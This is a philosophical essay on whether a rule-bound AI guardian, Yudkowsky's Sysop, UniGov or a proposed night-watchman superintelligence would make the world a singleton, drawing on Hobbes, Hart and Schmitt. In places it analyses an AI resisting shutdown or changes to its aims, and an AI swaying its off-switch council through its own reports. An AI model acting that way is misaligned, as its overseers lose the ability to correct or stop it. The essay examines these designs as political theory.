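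The reply doesn't work against Pablo's requirement, which is about how humanity behaves. Someone who accepts that requirement can deny that the guardian is a singleton, whatever its abilities.

Bostrom's reason for introducing the concept also weakens the reply. In the 2005 note, he writes that species able to solve global coordination problems may develop very differently in the long run from species that cannot, which is why it is useful to have one word for such different arrangements. An ability that the guardian never uses makes no difference to how humanity develops. People could not use the ability either, because the guardian would refuse to act and would stop anyone from building another agency strong enough to overrule it. The communities could still agree on a levy, but they would be as tempted to cheat as if the guardian did not exist.

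This is a good reason to think the guardian's world would lack much of what makes singletons interesting, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a singleton. Bostrom allows singletons to be bad or neutral, and a world dictator who didn't care about evolution would leave that problem just as unsolved. The guardian also has some effect on the long run, because it prevents wars that might otherwise end human history.

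### A guardian that can only defend

The reply from ability fails completely for a guardian whose means are limited, because it could not solve the evolutionary problem even if its goals changed.

An AI that cannot tax people is harder to design than it may seem, because a machine that can punish people can also tax them by threatening to punish those who don't pay. The AI must therefore have no way to strike at anyone. It might shoot down missiles, jam weapons, open locked gates and shelter its own hardware, but it could not bomb a treasury. It must also be unable to choose whom it protects, or it could demand payment for defending a community. The result would be something like an automatic shield that covers everybody, whether or not they cooperate.

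Researchers have discussed defences on this scale for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reports Freitas's conclusion that effective countermeasures against self-replicating systems should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The technologist Bill Joy wrote in 2000 that a shield against replicators that consume the living world looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. If Joy was right, a shield that could stop such replicators everywhere might be able to do much more than defend.

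The shield would also have to be unable to acquire the weapons it lacked. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it is unclear whether an AI that greatly excelled at one strategically important task could remain unable for long to gain the skills for the others.

If built, the shield could end the worst arms races by making most attacks pointless, but it could not ration the colonisation of space, redistribute wealth or tax fast-growing minds. The 2014 wording requires an agency that can solve all major coordination problems, so the shield would not make the world a singleton. It would also fail the control condition, because it could not collect taxes or change borders.

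Whether it could meet the supremacy condition depends partly on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. Suppose a shield of strength 1 can withstand attackers with a combined strength of 100. Ten communities of strength 1 pose no threat to it. But if they grow by 5 per cent a year while the shield stays as it is, their combined strength passes 100 after about 47 years. In general, if the shield has strength d and each unit of defence can withstand k units of attack, the shield holds as long as

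kd > s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

A large k keeps the shield safe for longer, but not for ever unless the shield grows as fast as the communities or the advantage of defence keeps increasing.

The shield could avoid being overtaken by disabling the factories where communities build their weapons. But a machine that can disable any factory can collect taxes by threatening to do so, and is then no longer limited by its means. The shield can therefore stay supreme without gaining the power to tax only if defence keeps a large enough advantage over attack indefinitely.

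Commenters on *Singletons Rule OK* disagreed about whether technology would favour defence. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about defenders who scatter their parts so unpredictably that an attacker must spend a lot of energy to find them. Critics replied that scattered parts would miss most of the sunlight they needed for power, and that the second law of thermodynamics strongly favours the aggressor. The discussion did not settle the question, and a shield's builders would have to be confident about weapons nobody had invented yet.

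If defence did keep its advantage, the shield could prevent every threat to its existence. But Bostrom's condition mentions "existence and supremacy", which suggests that supremacy is more than survival. A hermit in an unbreakable vault is safe from everyone, but nobody would call him supreme. The shield has a better claim because it overrules every community about killing and leaving. It qualifies if being supreme only means that nobody can overrule it, but not if a supreme agency must also be able to overrule others on whatever matter it chooses.

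The communities under the shield would have no authority above them on taxes, land or the settlement of space. Their world could reasonably be described as having thousands of powers at the highest level and one very reliable safety device. Under that description, it would fail even Bostrom's 2004 wording, which requires that there be no more than one independent decision-making power at the highest level.

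## What enforcing exit and preventing harm would require

The argument that the guardian governs too little to be a singleton assumes that the guardian can enforce its rules without controlling anything else. Force seems enough to free someone who is being kept from leaving, but that person also needs somewhere to go. If the guardian has to provide a destination by assigning land or telling communities whom to admit, it exercises the control it seemed to lack, and whether unused abilities count hardly matters.

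How much the guardian must control depends on how much the exit right promises.

### The right to leave and the ability to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks an exit right should guarantee little. In his "liberal archipelago", communities govern themselves as they like and tolerate one another. He regards the right to leave as the individual's only fundamental right, as Fagan explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006), and he understands it as a limit on authority: no community may coerce people into joining or staying. He also bans slavery and physical coercion, so his scheme resembles the guardian's mandate. But he wants a society that is not under the control of "any single authority", and the guardian is the kind of authority one might add to make sure nobody is forced to stay.

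Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother living in a village. He considers her free even if she doesn't know that she could live elsewhere, because she has not rejected her life and nobody would stop her from leaving if she did. He also accepts that people may lose a lot by leaving. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by quitting, but does nothing wrong.

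Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, defended a more demanding view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that a right to leave protects a woman only if it is "realistic", meaning that she is really able to use it. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) make a similar point in *Living According to Conscience* with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but has never heard of any other. Nobody coerces her, yet she can't leave. If she did hear of a better place, she would probably die on the way there, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to live decently.

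Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a free society has a duty to support people's capability to leave for a decent alternative, and they prefer a constitutional liberal state to any archipelago. This is awkward for anyone who wants to combine a realistic exit right with a minimal government, because the state they prefer exercises sovereignty and provides opportunities as well as protection.

The guardian's rule that any adult may leave any community could give people a formal right to exit, as Kukathas proposes, or a realistic one, as Okin proposes. To enforce a formal right, the guardian would only have to remove guards and open gates. To enforce a realistic right, it would also have to ensure that people know of alternatives, can survive the journey, can find a community that admits them and have the means to live there.

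The journey would be the easiest part of exit for the guardian to provide, since it could fly people out without governing anyone. Telling people about the alternatives would require more interference. If a community taught its children that nobody lived outside it, the guardian would have to broadcast over the elders' objections or send teachers, even though the community had not locked anyone in. The guardian would then control a small part of every child's education.

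Some obstacles would remain even for a well-informed woman with a free ticket. Fagan describes research by Sawitri Saharso on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as other women, but a wife who left her husband would probably lose her community and might lose her sense of who she was. Her family might not take her back because of the shame. Fagan claims only that some women in such communities are in this position, and asks of them, "exit into what?" The guardian could not help them much unless it changed how communities brought up girls.

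Other women may want neither to leave nor to be rescued. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) argues that state intervention often fails to help minority women, who may have good reasons not to want their relatives in prison. If a woman wanted to stay in her community but be treated better, the guardian would help her only if her treatment there breached the harm floor.

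The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh orders liberal positions by how much they ask of minority communities. Some liberals ask only for basic civility, such as not committing murder. Kukathas also asks communities to let dissenters leave, and Will Kymlicka asks them to respect basic liberties and sexual equality among their own members. The guardian would ask roughly what Kukathas does, but making the right to leave realistic would bring its demands closer to Kymlicka's, since girls without schooling or money of their own can't easily leave.

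Children make even the formal right harder to enforce. Because the rule covers only adults, somebody has to decide when childhood ends. If the communities decide, one of them could set the age of majority at 60. If the guardian decides, it determines worldwide who may leave home without permission. The guardian must also decide whether a mother who leaves may take her children. She is unlikely to go without them, but if the guardian lets her take them, it overrules the father and the community's custody law. Kukathas would leave children to their parents and communities, and he admits that horrible practices could follow.

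### Fifty people whom nobody will admit

Suppose 50 of a community's 1,000 members want to leave. They know of nine other communities, and the guardian will transport them to any of these, but all nine refuse to admit them. These refusals don't break the guardian's rules.

The guardian could compel the nine to admit them. If it divided the fifty as evenly as possible, no community would take more than six people, an increase of 0.6 per cent for a community of 1,000. But the guardian would be deciding who lived where, perhaps splitting up friends and placing atheists in a monastery. Members of the nine communities would also lose part of what attracts them, which is that everyone there wants to live by the same rules.

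The guardian could instead set land aside. If the original community held 100 square kilometres, an equal share for the fifty would be 5 square kilometres. The guardian could take this land from the community or keep a reserve elsewhere, but it would have to stop others from settling the reserve first. One settlement might not be enough. If one in twenty of the new settlers also wanted to leave, two or three people would be looking for land, and they could hardly found a community by themselves.

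Philosophers sometimes avoid this difficulty by imagining a world with plenty of room. *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses Michael Otsuka's thought experiment about an archipelago with a "superfluity" of habitable islands and cheap, fast travel between them. Dissenters there can take an empty island without asking anyone to admit them, but once the islands run out, somebody has to decide who gives way.

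If the guardian neither compels admission nor provides land, these fifty are allowed to leave but have nowhere to go. Kukathas could accept this, since their own community has not coerced them. Communities could also exploit it by agreeing never to admit one another's members. If all ten did so, nobody could move, even though every community let its members leave. If one community broke the agreement, members of the other nine could move there, but its own members would still have nowhere to go. The value of a formal exit right to any person therefore depends on whether another community will admit them.

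The guardian could try to avoid the choice by paying a community to take the fifty, but it would need money, and all nine might refuse at any price. It could instead build an artificial island, but it would then have to keep other people off it, which again means allocating territory.

Land alone would not keep the fifty alive either. The guardian lets communities take nine tenths of everyone's income, so presumably a community could also confiscate whatever a leaver owned. If starting again cost $20,000 per person, the fifty would need $1 million. If the 950 who stayed had to pay this, each would owe about $1,053. They might object that they had paid for the leavers' schooling and were owed money themselves, and whoever settled the dispute would be deciding something very like a tax.

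A guardian that guarantees the fifty a destination therefore meets the control condition through its actions. It controls migration if it compels communities to admit them, or allocates territory, which Bostrom names explicitly, if it sets land aside. It would have the same power over every community, on a matter that states guard closely, which weakens the objection that finding room for fifty people is not control over a *major* feature of the world. That objection is much stronger against a guardian that enforces only the formal right, because such a guardian can let all ten communities keep their borders and their money.

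### Who counts as a victim, and of what

Enforcing the harm floor would require deciding who counts as a person, and people disagree about that even though almost everybody condemns killing, torture and slavery. They disagree, for example, about whether abortion kills a person. If the guardian left the question to each community, a community that wanted slaves could declare that its slaves were not persons. But imposing a complete answer of its own would mean settling one of the most bitter disputes in politics for everybody.

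The AI might compromise by protecting every human being after birth and leaving the other cases to the communities. This would stop the slaveholders, but it would not protect a conscious machine. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a world-governing AI to stop people from creating even "a tormentable AI on their home computer". To do that, the governing AI would need to know what every computer was running and which programs could suffer.

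The guardian also needs a definition of torture. Kukathas concedes that his archipelago could contain female genital mutilation and ritual scarring. A guardian that classed genital mutilation as torture would overrule parents who considered it their duty to have their daughters cut. Baccarini and Perhat quote the political philosopher Brian Barry's list of things people everywhere recognise as bad, which includes physical pain, denial of food and water, and loss of liberty. Prisons take away liberty by design, so a guardian that used Barry's list as its minimum standard would have to supervise criminal justice worldwide.

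Some deaths are hard to classify as killings. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers violence and theft, from a loose one, which also covers indirect harms such as the effects of tobacco advertising. He worries that the loose principle revives old struggles to control other people's lives. Pollution falls between the two. If a factory's smoke raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million neighbours, it kills about ten of them a year, though nobody can say which ten. A guardian that counts these deaths as killings has to regulate industry.

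The guardian would also have to watch people. To prevent torture in a cellar, it must find out about the torture before it begins. Its rule restrains communities, so it could perhaps leave private murders to the local police. The forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent peacekeeper that would likewise leave one-off murders to nation-states. According to the post, preparations for an invasion would probably be easy to see, and bioterrorism somewhat harder.

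The guardian would need to look more closely than that. A mayor who wanted a critic dead could encourage a mob and tell the police to stay at home. The guardian would have to have watched the mayor to know that the community was responsible. Watching everybody would also produce mistakes. If the guardian monitored eight billion people and wrongly intervened once a day for every million of them, it would act against 8,000 innocent people a day.

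A guardian limited by its capabilities could not tax, partly because it had no way to assess incomes. Sensors that could monitor every private space well enough to enforce the harm floor could also show it what people earn. Surveillance is not control in itself, but some other limit would then have to prevent the guardian from taxing, such as an inability to threaten people who did not pay.

### The Sysop

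Proposed AIs and governments of this kind usually have more to do than the guardian does. Yudkowsky's Sysop, for example, is a single AI that would act as an underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. It would come into being if the first friendly AI to surpass humans judged the arrangement best.

Yudkowsky contrasts it with the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people are minds running on computers and live in independent cities called polises. He doubts that such a world could stay peaceful, because new AIs would keep arriving. He compares this to "flipping through the deck", where anyone who turns over enough cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor. The chance that *n* of them are all harmless is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent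 for 100 AIs and less than 1 per cent for 500. Yudkowsky expects an aggressor to consume everyone who is not already protected by another superintelligence.

Perfect defences would protect existing polises, but they would also create what Yudkowsky calls the "hell polis" problem. The rulers of one polis could create and torture trillions of conscious victims, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Under the Sysop, people might still live in communities with very different rules, but the underlying system would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a conscious being.

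The two arguments support having an enforcer beneath every community, but they don't show that it must be one machine. Several trustworthy AIs could agree to inspect every new one, but they would have to act together very reliably, and Bostrom might well count them as a singleton if they did. Yudkowsky treats the Sysop as a prediction about what would work best. He writes that if someone showed that neither problem existed, his reason for expecting a Sysop would disappear.

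Yudkowsky hopes that the Sysop would be "utterly unobtrusive", yet it would begin by dividing up the Solar System. It would offer everybody a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, which means moving one's mind onto a computer. Each person who uploaded would receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, since about six billion people were alive in 2001. Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, and might soon impoverish themselves by doing so. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who creates a new citizen should have to give them at least one "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power for the citizen to think at full speed and form new memories for as long as the universe lasts. Someone whose share contained 1,000 such spaces could create 999 citizens and keep one to live in.

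With equal shares, the fifty people whom nobody would admit could pool their shares and found a community without anyone's permission. But leaving would be easy for them only because the Sysop had already allocated nearly all the territory and limited how many children people could create. The Sysop clearly meets the control condition, even if people seldom notice it.

### The night watchman

The forum post takes its title from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The author imagines that the leading powers, perhaps the United States and China, would build such an AI to avoid a dangerous race. It would have these duties:

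- Stop countries from invading one another, and prevent catastrophes such as genocide and large-scale bioterrorism.
- Observe the world closely enough to do this, while intruding as little as possible.
- Block the training of rival superintelligences that might threaten the peace, or audit them.
- Resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure settled in advance.
- Stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early.
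- Prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI.
- Prevent extortion and other underhand tactics in negotiations.

The list contains no exit right, and the AI would not run schools or hospitals, but its duties go far beyond stopping wars. If Singapore bought a claim to much of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the AI would turn the probes back. It would thereby decide who could not have any of the universe yet, although the author says it would not decide how to allocate it.

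An AI that turns back every invasion would also affect territory on Earth, because it would protect whatever borders exist when it starts work. (The author accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan.) A commenter on the post pointed out that war is currently the last resort in disputes between countries, so if war is banned, what replaces it is very important. Existing property rights could be the last resort on Earth, but there is no obvious equivalent in space, where nobody owns most things.

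The guardian faces the same problem with its ban on killing. It can protect existing borders, draw new ones, or let communities settle them by non-lethal force, as the settlers' neighbours did with tear gas. Only the last option avoids allocating territory, and people may not much value the peace it leaves them.

The night watchman proposal includes a possible way for an AI to avoid levying taxes. Its author is undecided about how the AI should get resources, but thinks it might earn them by taking part in the world economy. The guardian could pay for its sensors and aircraft the same way. The post once calls the AI "the singleton night watchman", though probably only to distinguish the main proposal from a version with two AIs.

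### Archipelago

Alexander's design is built around exit. He imagines a wizard who reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. The wizard later organises the colonies under a central government called UniGov. UniGov does a good deal more than let people leave, although Alexander says it "does very very little".

UniGov keeps an army, to which every community contributes. It uses the army to stop invasions and to act against communities whose carbon emissions threaten others. No community may broadcast media into another that doesn't want it. Anyone who wants to leave their community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and if the community tries to stop them, UniGov destroys its city.

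Alexander recognizes that a child might not know that leaving is possible, or might believe that it would be wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends its own teachers to give every child a class about the other communities. The fifty also have somewhere to go, because UniGov's capital has promised to admit anyone, and a large enough group can have a ship to uninhabited land.

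Alexander suggests that when people educate their children in a high-tax community and then leave to avoid paying for other people's children, UniGov should make them pay higher taxes in their new homes. So a government that he designed to let people go their own way collects taxes, helps to settle land and shapes every child's education. Some of UniGov's work, such as stopping unwanted broadcasts, serves purposes other than exit or harm prevention, but the class, the ticket and the capital are all needed to make exit possible in practice.

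Alexander doubts that exit rights would do much in the real world, where there is no empty frontier. Americans can move freely between fifty states with different taxes and laws, but few do so for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. If most people would stay anyway, the guardian might rarely have to find land for anyone. It would still need the power to do so, because a guarantee of exit has to cover the people who want to leave.

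### Compensating those it disarms

Alexander likens UniGov to the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state. Nozick thought that even such a state owes something to the people whose use of force it restricts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a world without government in which people hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate a territory. Some people there have not joined it and prefer to punish wrongdoers themselves, but the agency considers their methods unreliable and forbids their use against its clients.

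Nozick argues that the agency must compensate these people if the ban puts them at a disadvantage. It can do this by protecting them against its clients, though it may have to charge some of them less than the service costs. Once the agency protects everyone in its territory, it is a minimal state. The paying clients cover part of the cost, but Nozick denies that this redistributes wealth, because the payment compensates for a ban that benefits those clients.

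The guardian also forbids people to build a machine that could disable it, even if they have never harmed anyone. In return, it already protects them from killing, torture and slavery. But a community might have wanted such a machine to keep its neighbours out of its valley. To make up for that loss, the guardian would have to defend the valley for its owners, which would require deciding who owns it.

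The guardian may owe communities little compensation. It lets them keep lesser weapons and places their neighbours under the same ban, so most communities may be safer than they would be if anyone could build a superweapon. Nozick's principle is also a moral one, so a guardian that refused to compensate anybody would act wrongly by his standards but would be no weaker. The principle therefore gives the guardian a reason to take on more control, but it doesn't show that the guardian needs more control to enforce its rules.

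### Leaving the guardian's reach

Even with a generous exit right, someone who leaves her community to join another or found her own still lives under the guardian's rules. To escape those rules, she would have to go somewhere the guardian could not enforce them, and Bostrom's definition limits how far the guardian can allow this and still be a singleton.

Suppose a group of settlers wants to live on Mars without the guardian. If the guardian sends its sensors and weapons with them, it still governs them. If it lets them go without conditions, they become an independent colony within its reach, which Bostrom rules out for a singleton.

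Even if the guardian let settlers leave only without weapons, their colony could eventually become stronger than the guardian. If the colony started with a strength of 0.1 and grew by 5 per cent a year while the guardian stayed at 11, it would overtake the guardian after about 96 years. The world would have stopped being a singleton long before then, because Bostrom's condition depends on whether the colony is independent and within reach, not on its strength.

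Settlers could leave without ending the singleton if they travelled so far that they and the guardian could no longer affect each other. Mars is much too close for that, and so is the nearest star, about four light years away. In practice, then, a guardian that keeps its world a singleton can't let people live beyond its rules. Yudkowsky's Sysop would follow humanity into space, and the night watchman would turn back unauthorised probes.

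UniGov does not govern the whole world, since Alexander describes the Archipelago as defending civilisation against "the barbaric outside world". If that world is independent and within reach, the Archipelago is not part of a singleton, even though UniGov has an army, collects taxes and sends teachers to every child. A guardian that only enforced the right to leave and prevented atrocities would have a better claim to be a singleton, provided that nobody within reach lived outside its rules.

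## Whether the AI is at the highest level if people can amend or stop it

Nobody can amend the guardian's three rules or switch it off, so it is clearly at the highest level in its world. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that people could change the night watchman's aims or retire it by following procedures settled in advance. If some group can use those procedures, that group may be the highest agency, and the AI may just work for it.

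### The AI's position and the world's

Suppose ten major powers can change the guardian's rules whenever all ten agree. They vote for a 3 per cent levy on the fastest-growing minds, and the guardian collects it. The guardian is still stronger than everyone else combined, but it carries out the ten powers' decisions, much as an army obeys a government it could overthrow.

If the ten powers can amend or stop the AI through their procedure, the AI is no longer the highest agency, but the world can still be a singleton. Acting through that procedure, the ten powers are a single agency with nobody above them, and the AI is their tool. This fits Bostrom's remark that the inhabitants of a singleton might decide its goals.

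The power to amend the guardian weakens the AI's claim to be at the highest level, but it strengthens the case that the world is a singleton. One objection to the original guardian was that its ability to tax made no difference, because it would never use that ability and nobody could make it do so. The ten powers could make an amendable guardian tax, and could also have it deal with the other problems it would otherwise leave alone, so the world would do better on the coordination test.

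### Hobbes on rulers whom others can limit

Thomas Hobbes (1651) argues in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that if other people can limit a king's power, he "is not superior" to them. Since a sovereign must be supreme, Hobbes concludes that sovereignty belongs to those who can limit the king. In his example, Sparta's kings led the armies, but sovereignty lay with the ephors, a board of magistrates. If somebody could limit the ephors too, we would have to keep looking until we found a person or assembly that nobody could limit.

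By this reasoning, an amendable guardian commands the strongest force in the world but, like a Spartan king, is not sovereign. The original guardian is sovereign because nobody can limit it.

Hobbes would not have counted the AI's three rules as a limit on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* quotes his argument that a sovereign subject to the laws is subject only to himself, which is no subjection at all. According to the encyclopedia's *Constitutionalism*, the nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin likewise thought that a legally limited sovereign would have to command himself, which nobody can do except figuratively.

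This argument works better for kings than for the guardian. A king who promises not to tax can change his mind, so his promise does little to restrain him. The guardian cannot adopt taxation as a goal, and its rules are part of its goals rather than orders it gives itself. It can be sovereign in Hobbes's sense, with no superior, and still be more tightly bound than any king.

Hobbes also shows that it matters who holds the power to amend. The Roman people governed Judea through an official, and he points out that Rome, a democracy to its own people, was a monarch to the Judeans, who had no part in its government. If only the major powers can amend the guardian, people in smaller countries are in the Judeans' position. Their world may still be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require any particular number of people to share in the decisions.

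### Hart on limits without a superior

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject* of *The Concept of Law*, argues that a ruler's power can be limited without anyone being above him. He imagines a king called Rex whose orders everyone accepts as law, except that any law providing for imprisonment without trial is invalid. If Rex issues such a law, his attempt to make law fails and the courts ignore it, but he has disobeyed no one. Hart calls this kind of limit a disability rather than a duty. Rex's authority is both limited and the highest in the country.

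Hart then examines Austin's search for an unlimited sovereign in modern democracies. The United States Congress cannot abolish certain rights by ordinary legislation, so Austin identifies the sovereign as the citizens who elect legislatures. Hart objects that voters can act as a body only because rules say who may vote and what counts as an election. Those rules cannot be orders from the electorate, since there is no electorate without them.

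Some limits are also beyond any amending power. The American constitution forbids amendments that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and the German constitution forbids any amendment of two of its articles. Austin's defenders could say that society as a whole has tacitly ordered these limits by not revolting against them. Hart replies that we could then no longer distinguish revolution from legislation.

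If Hart is right, a guardian bound by fixed rules can be the highest authority without having unlimited authority, and we need not look for a person behind the rules. Bostrom's definition also requires only that the agency be highest, so limits alone would not disqualify the guardian.

Hart's account does not apply perfectly to the guardian, because Hart is describing legal authority, while Bostrom's two powers are matters of fact. When Rex exceeds his authority, courts and officials treat his order as void. If the guardian demanded a tax, people could declare the demand void, but they would still have to pay. A disability therefore limits the guardian's power only if the guardian respects it.

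### Schmitt on emergencies

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later supported the Nazis, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that ordinary law cannot deal with it. He argued that nobody can foresee the details of such a danger, so a constitution can at most name the person who will act. That person decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. George Schwab, in his *Introduction* to the English translation, describes a sovereign who slumbers in normal times and wakes when a crisis approaches.

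Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, and the only way to deflect it is to seize rockets and fuel from every community. The guardian's rules do not cover asteroids. By Schmitt's test, the guardian is sovereign if it can set its rules aside, but if a council can authorise it to do so, the council is sovereign. The original guardian cannot set its rules aside and has no council, so nobody is sovereign by that test, and the asteroid will hit unless the communities cooperate voluntarily.

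Schmitt held that no legal order could function without a sovereign of this kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that many Western democracies seem to have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole law. These countries may be badly prepared for an extreme emergency, but it would be implausible to say that they have no legal order. Likewise, the guardian's world could have a highest agency even if that agency could do nothing about an asteroid.

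Schmitt's test is more informative when applied to the ban on rivals, where a fixed rule still leaves the guardian a great deal to decide. To enforce the ban, the guardian has to predict which machines could disable it, and its builders could not list all the inventions of the next century in advance. Under the original design, the guardian always decides whether a new kind of computer is a threat. If it concluded that advanced physics courses would lead to dangerous machines, it could close universities and still be following its rules as it understood them.

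### Five designs

The table shows how these ideas apply to five arrangements. If an agency's unused abilities count, as assumed here, the original guardian is enough to make its world a singleton.

| Design | Highest agency | Is the world a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| A guardian no one can amend | The guardian | Yes |
| A guardian the major powers can amend by consensus | The major powers, if they are able to reach agreement; otherwise the guardian | Yes |
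| A guardian with an off switch held by a council | The council and the guardian together | Yes, while the guardian is on and outsiders cannot capture the switch |
| Two guardians that oversee each other | The pair, if they can settle their disputes; otherwise there are two | Only if they can settle their disputes |
| A moral code enforced by everyone, with no central AI | The code together with its followers | Only if the code coordinates them and settles disputes about its meaning |

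The council with the off switch is superior to the guardian by Hobbes's argument, but it can only stop the guardian, not direct it. The guardian decides nearly everything else within its rules. A council that wanted a new tax could threaten to use the switch, but the guardian's mandate would not let it give in. If the council carried out the threat, it would have no force of its own to collect the tax.

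On its own, a guardian with an off switch cannot meet the supremacy condition, because it cannot prevent a threat to its own existence. But if the council and the guardian form one agency, using the switch is that agency's decision to end itself, as when a federation votes to dissolve. Somebody else could still get control of the switch. If the council has nine members and acts by majority, a community needs to bribe or blackmail only five people, which is much easier than defeating the guardian in battle. The guardian would therefore have to protect the council members and probably spy on them.

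A commenter on the night-watchman post imagines a coalition of world powers setting up a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers. The council would have to monitor its own founders constantly, because each would be tempted to evade it and try to seize supremacy. The commenter doubts that this arrangement would be stable for long.

The council also needs to know when to use the switch. Hobbes notes that when an infant inherits a crown, other people govern in the child's name. He thinks a large assembly is in much the same position because it has to follow the advice of its majority. A council that depended on the guardian's own reports would be more like the infant than the assembly, because the guardian could influence whether the council ever used its switch.

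### Two guardians

The night-watchman post suggests that if the United States and China cannot trust a single AI, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman the rest of the world.

Suppose each watchman has a strength of 11 and the ten communities have a combined strength of 10. Either watchman can defeat all the communities, but if one sides with the communities, the other faces a combined strength of 21, so neither watchman can guarantee anything alone. Together they have a strength of 22, so the guarantee holds as long as they cooperate.

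In the post's example of how cooperation might fail, the American watchman wants to stop China from invading Taiwan, and the Chinese watchman wants to stop the American one from intervening. The post leaves open how they would resolve this. Hobbes thought that two sovereigns over the same people would oppose each other, divide a power that has to remain whole, and bring back war.

Bostrom is more accommodating, since his 2004 list of possible singletons includes "a stable alliance of leading powers". But he requires a singleton to have "some kind of mechanism or decision procedure" for solving its internal coordination problems. Two watchmen could therefore be a single agency if they had such a procedure, but otherwise their world has two agencies at the highest level.

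Not every procedure would help. If the watchmen agreed that neither would act unless both approved, the invasion of Taiwan would still go ahead, because doing nothing favours the invader. Another commenter on the post would rather give the watchmen completely separate jurisdictions and let people move between them. That would avoid some disputes but leave two independent powers within reach of each other, so the world would not be a singleton.

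The post also suggests dividing one watchman into parts, like the branches of the American government. One system would choose an action, a second would check that the mandate allowed it, and a third would carry it out. If they disagreed, the watchman would do nothing. This design has a single highest agency, because no part can act without the others.

### When the amending powers disagree

According to the post, amending the night watchman's duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers, which is hard to reach. If each of ten powers has an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, all ten will support it only about 11 per cent of the time. If only eight of the ten had to agree, it would pass about 68 per cent of the time.

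While the powers disagree, the guardian keeps enforcing its existing rules. A single power that likes those rules can preserve them indefinitely by voting against every change. This veto does not make that power the ruler of the world, because it cannot change the rules on its own.

The builders could instead have the guardian shut down unless all ten powers renew its mandate every decade. Any one power could then end the guardian by refusing, whereas a guardian that continues by default would stay in place if the powers were deadlocked. Even if each power had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the guardian would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving its first renewal.

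If the guardian continues by default and nobody amends it for a century, this may not show that the powers endorse its rules. Hobbes infers that a king wants a custom to stand if he could change it "by a word" and does not, but ten governments cannot change the guardian's rules that easily. Hart observes that when people fail to use an amending power as complicated as the American one, their failure may be better evidence of ignorance or indifference than of their wishes.

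Another view is that the powers are still sovereign but asleep. The historian Richard Tuck has revived an idea he finds in Hobbes, that a people can be sovereign while leaving all the daily work of government to others. In *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, Field (2020) explains that this view is attractive because a sleeping democratic sovereign may wake up and hold the government to account. She rejects the underlying distinction between sovereignty and government on textual and conceptual grounds.

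If the guardian controls taxation because it could tax if it tried, then the sleeping sovereign's unused power seems to count too, since the ten powers could amend the guardian if they all voted to. But the ten powers, unlike the guardian, are one agent only if they have a way of reaching decisions together. A unanimity rule gives them one, though a poor one. If their interests are so opposed that they will never all agree on anything, it is hard to see what makes them a single agency, and the guardian is then at the top in practice. The world remains a singleton in either case, because the guardian enforces the same rules whether the powers are asleep or deadlocked.

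### When the guardian interprets its own amendment rule

The night-watchman post recommends that the amendment rule not name the United States and China. They may not matter much in a hundred years, and naming them could let them keep power they no longer deserved. But if the rule refers only to "major powers", somebody has to decide which countries qualify.

Suppose the rule gives a vote to every country that produces at least 5 per cent of the world's output. Nine countries want an amendment and a tenth opposes it. The tenth produces 5.2 per cent at market exchange rates but 4.8 per cent when adjusted for local prices, and the rule does not specify which measure to use. The amendment fails if the guardian uses exchange rates and passes if it adjusts for prices, so the guardian decides the outcome even though the countries have the power to amend.

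Hobbes describes a similar problem with kings who accept power on conditions in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*. If the subjects claim that the king has broken the conditions and he denies it, there is "no Judge to decide the controversie", and they are back to settling it by force. Force would be of little use to the nine countries in a dispute with the guardian.

The guardian would both interpret the rule and enforce its interpretation. National courts also interpret constitutions, and judges aren't generally thought to rule the country, but courts usually depend on other people to carry out their judgments.

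The obvious remedy is to have a separate panel interpret the rule, and the post suggests one made up of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance. The guardian would have to accept the panel's rulings even when it thought them mistaken, as people accept a final court's. Disputes could still arise over whether the panel's members had been properly appointed, and a second panel to settle those would raise the same question. In practice such disputes often stop early because most cases are clear, and a guardian that reliably deferred in those would leave the countries with most of their power.

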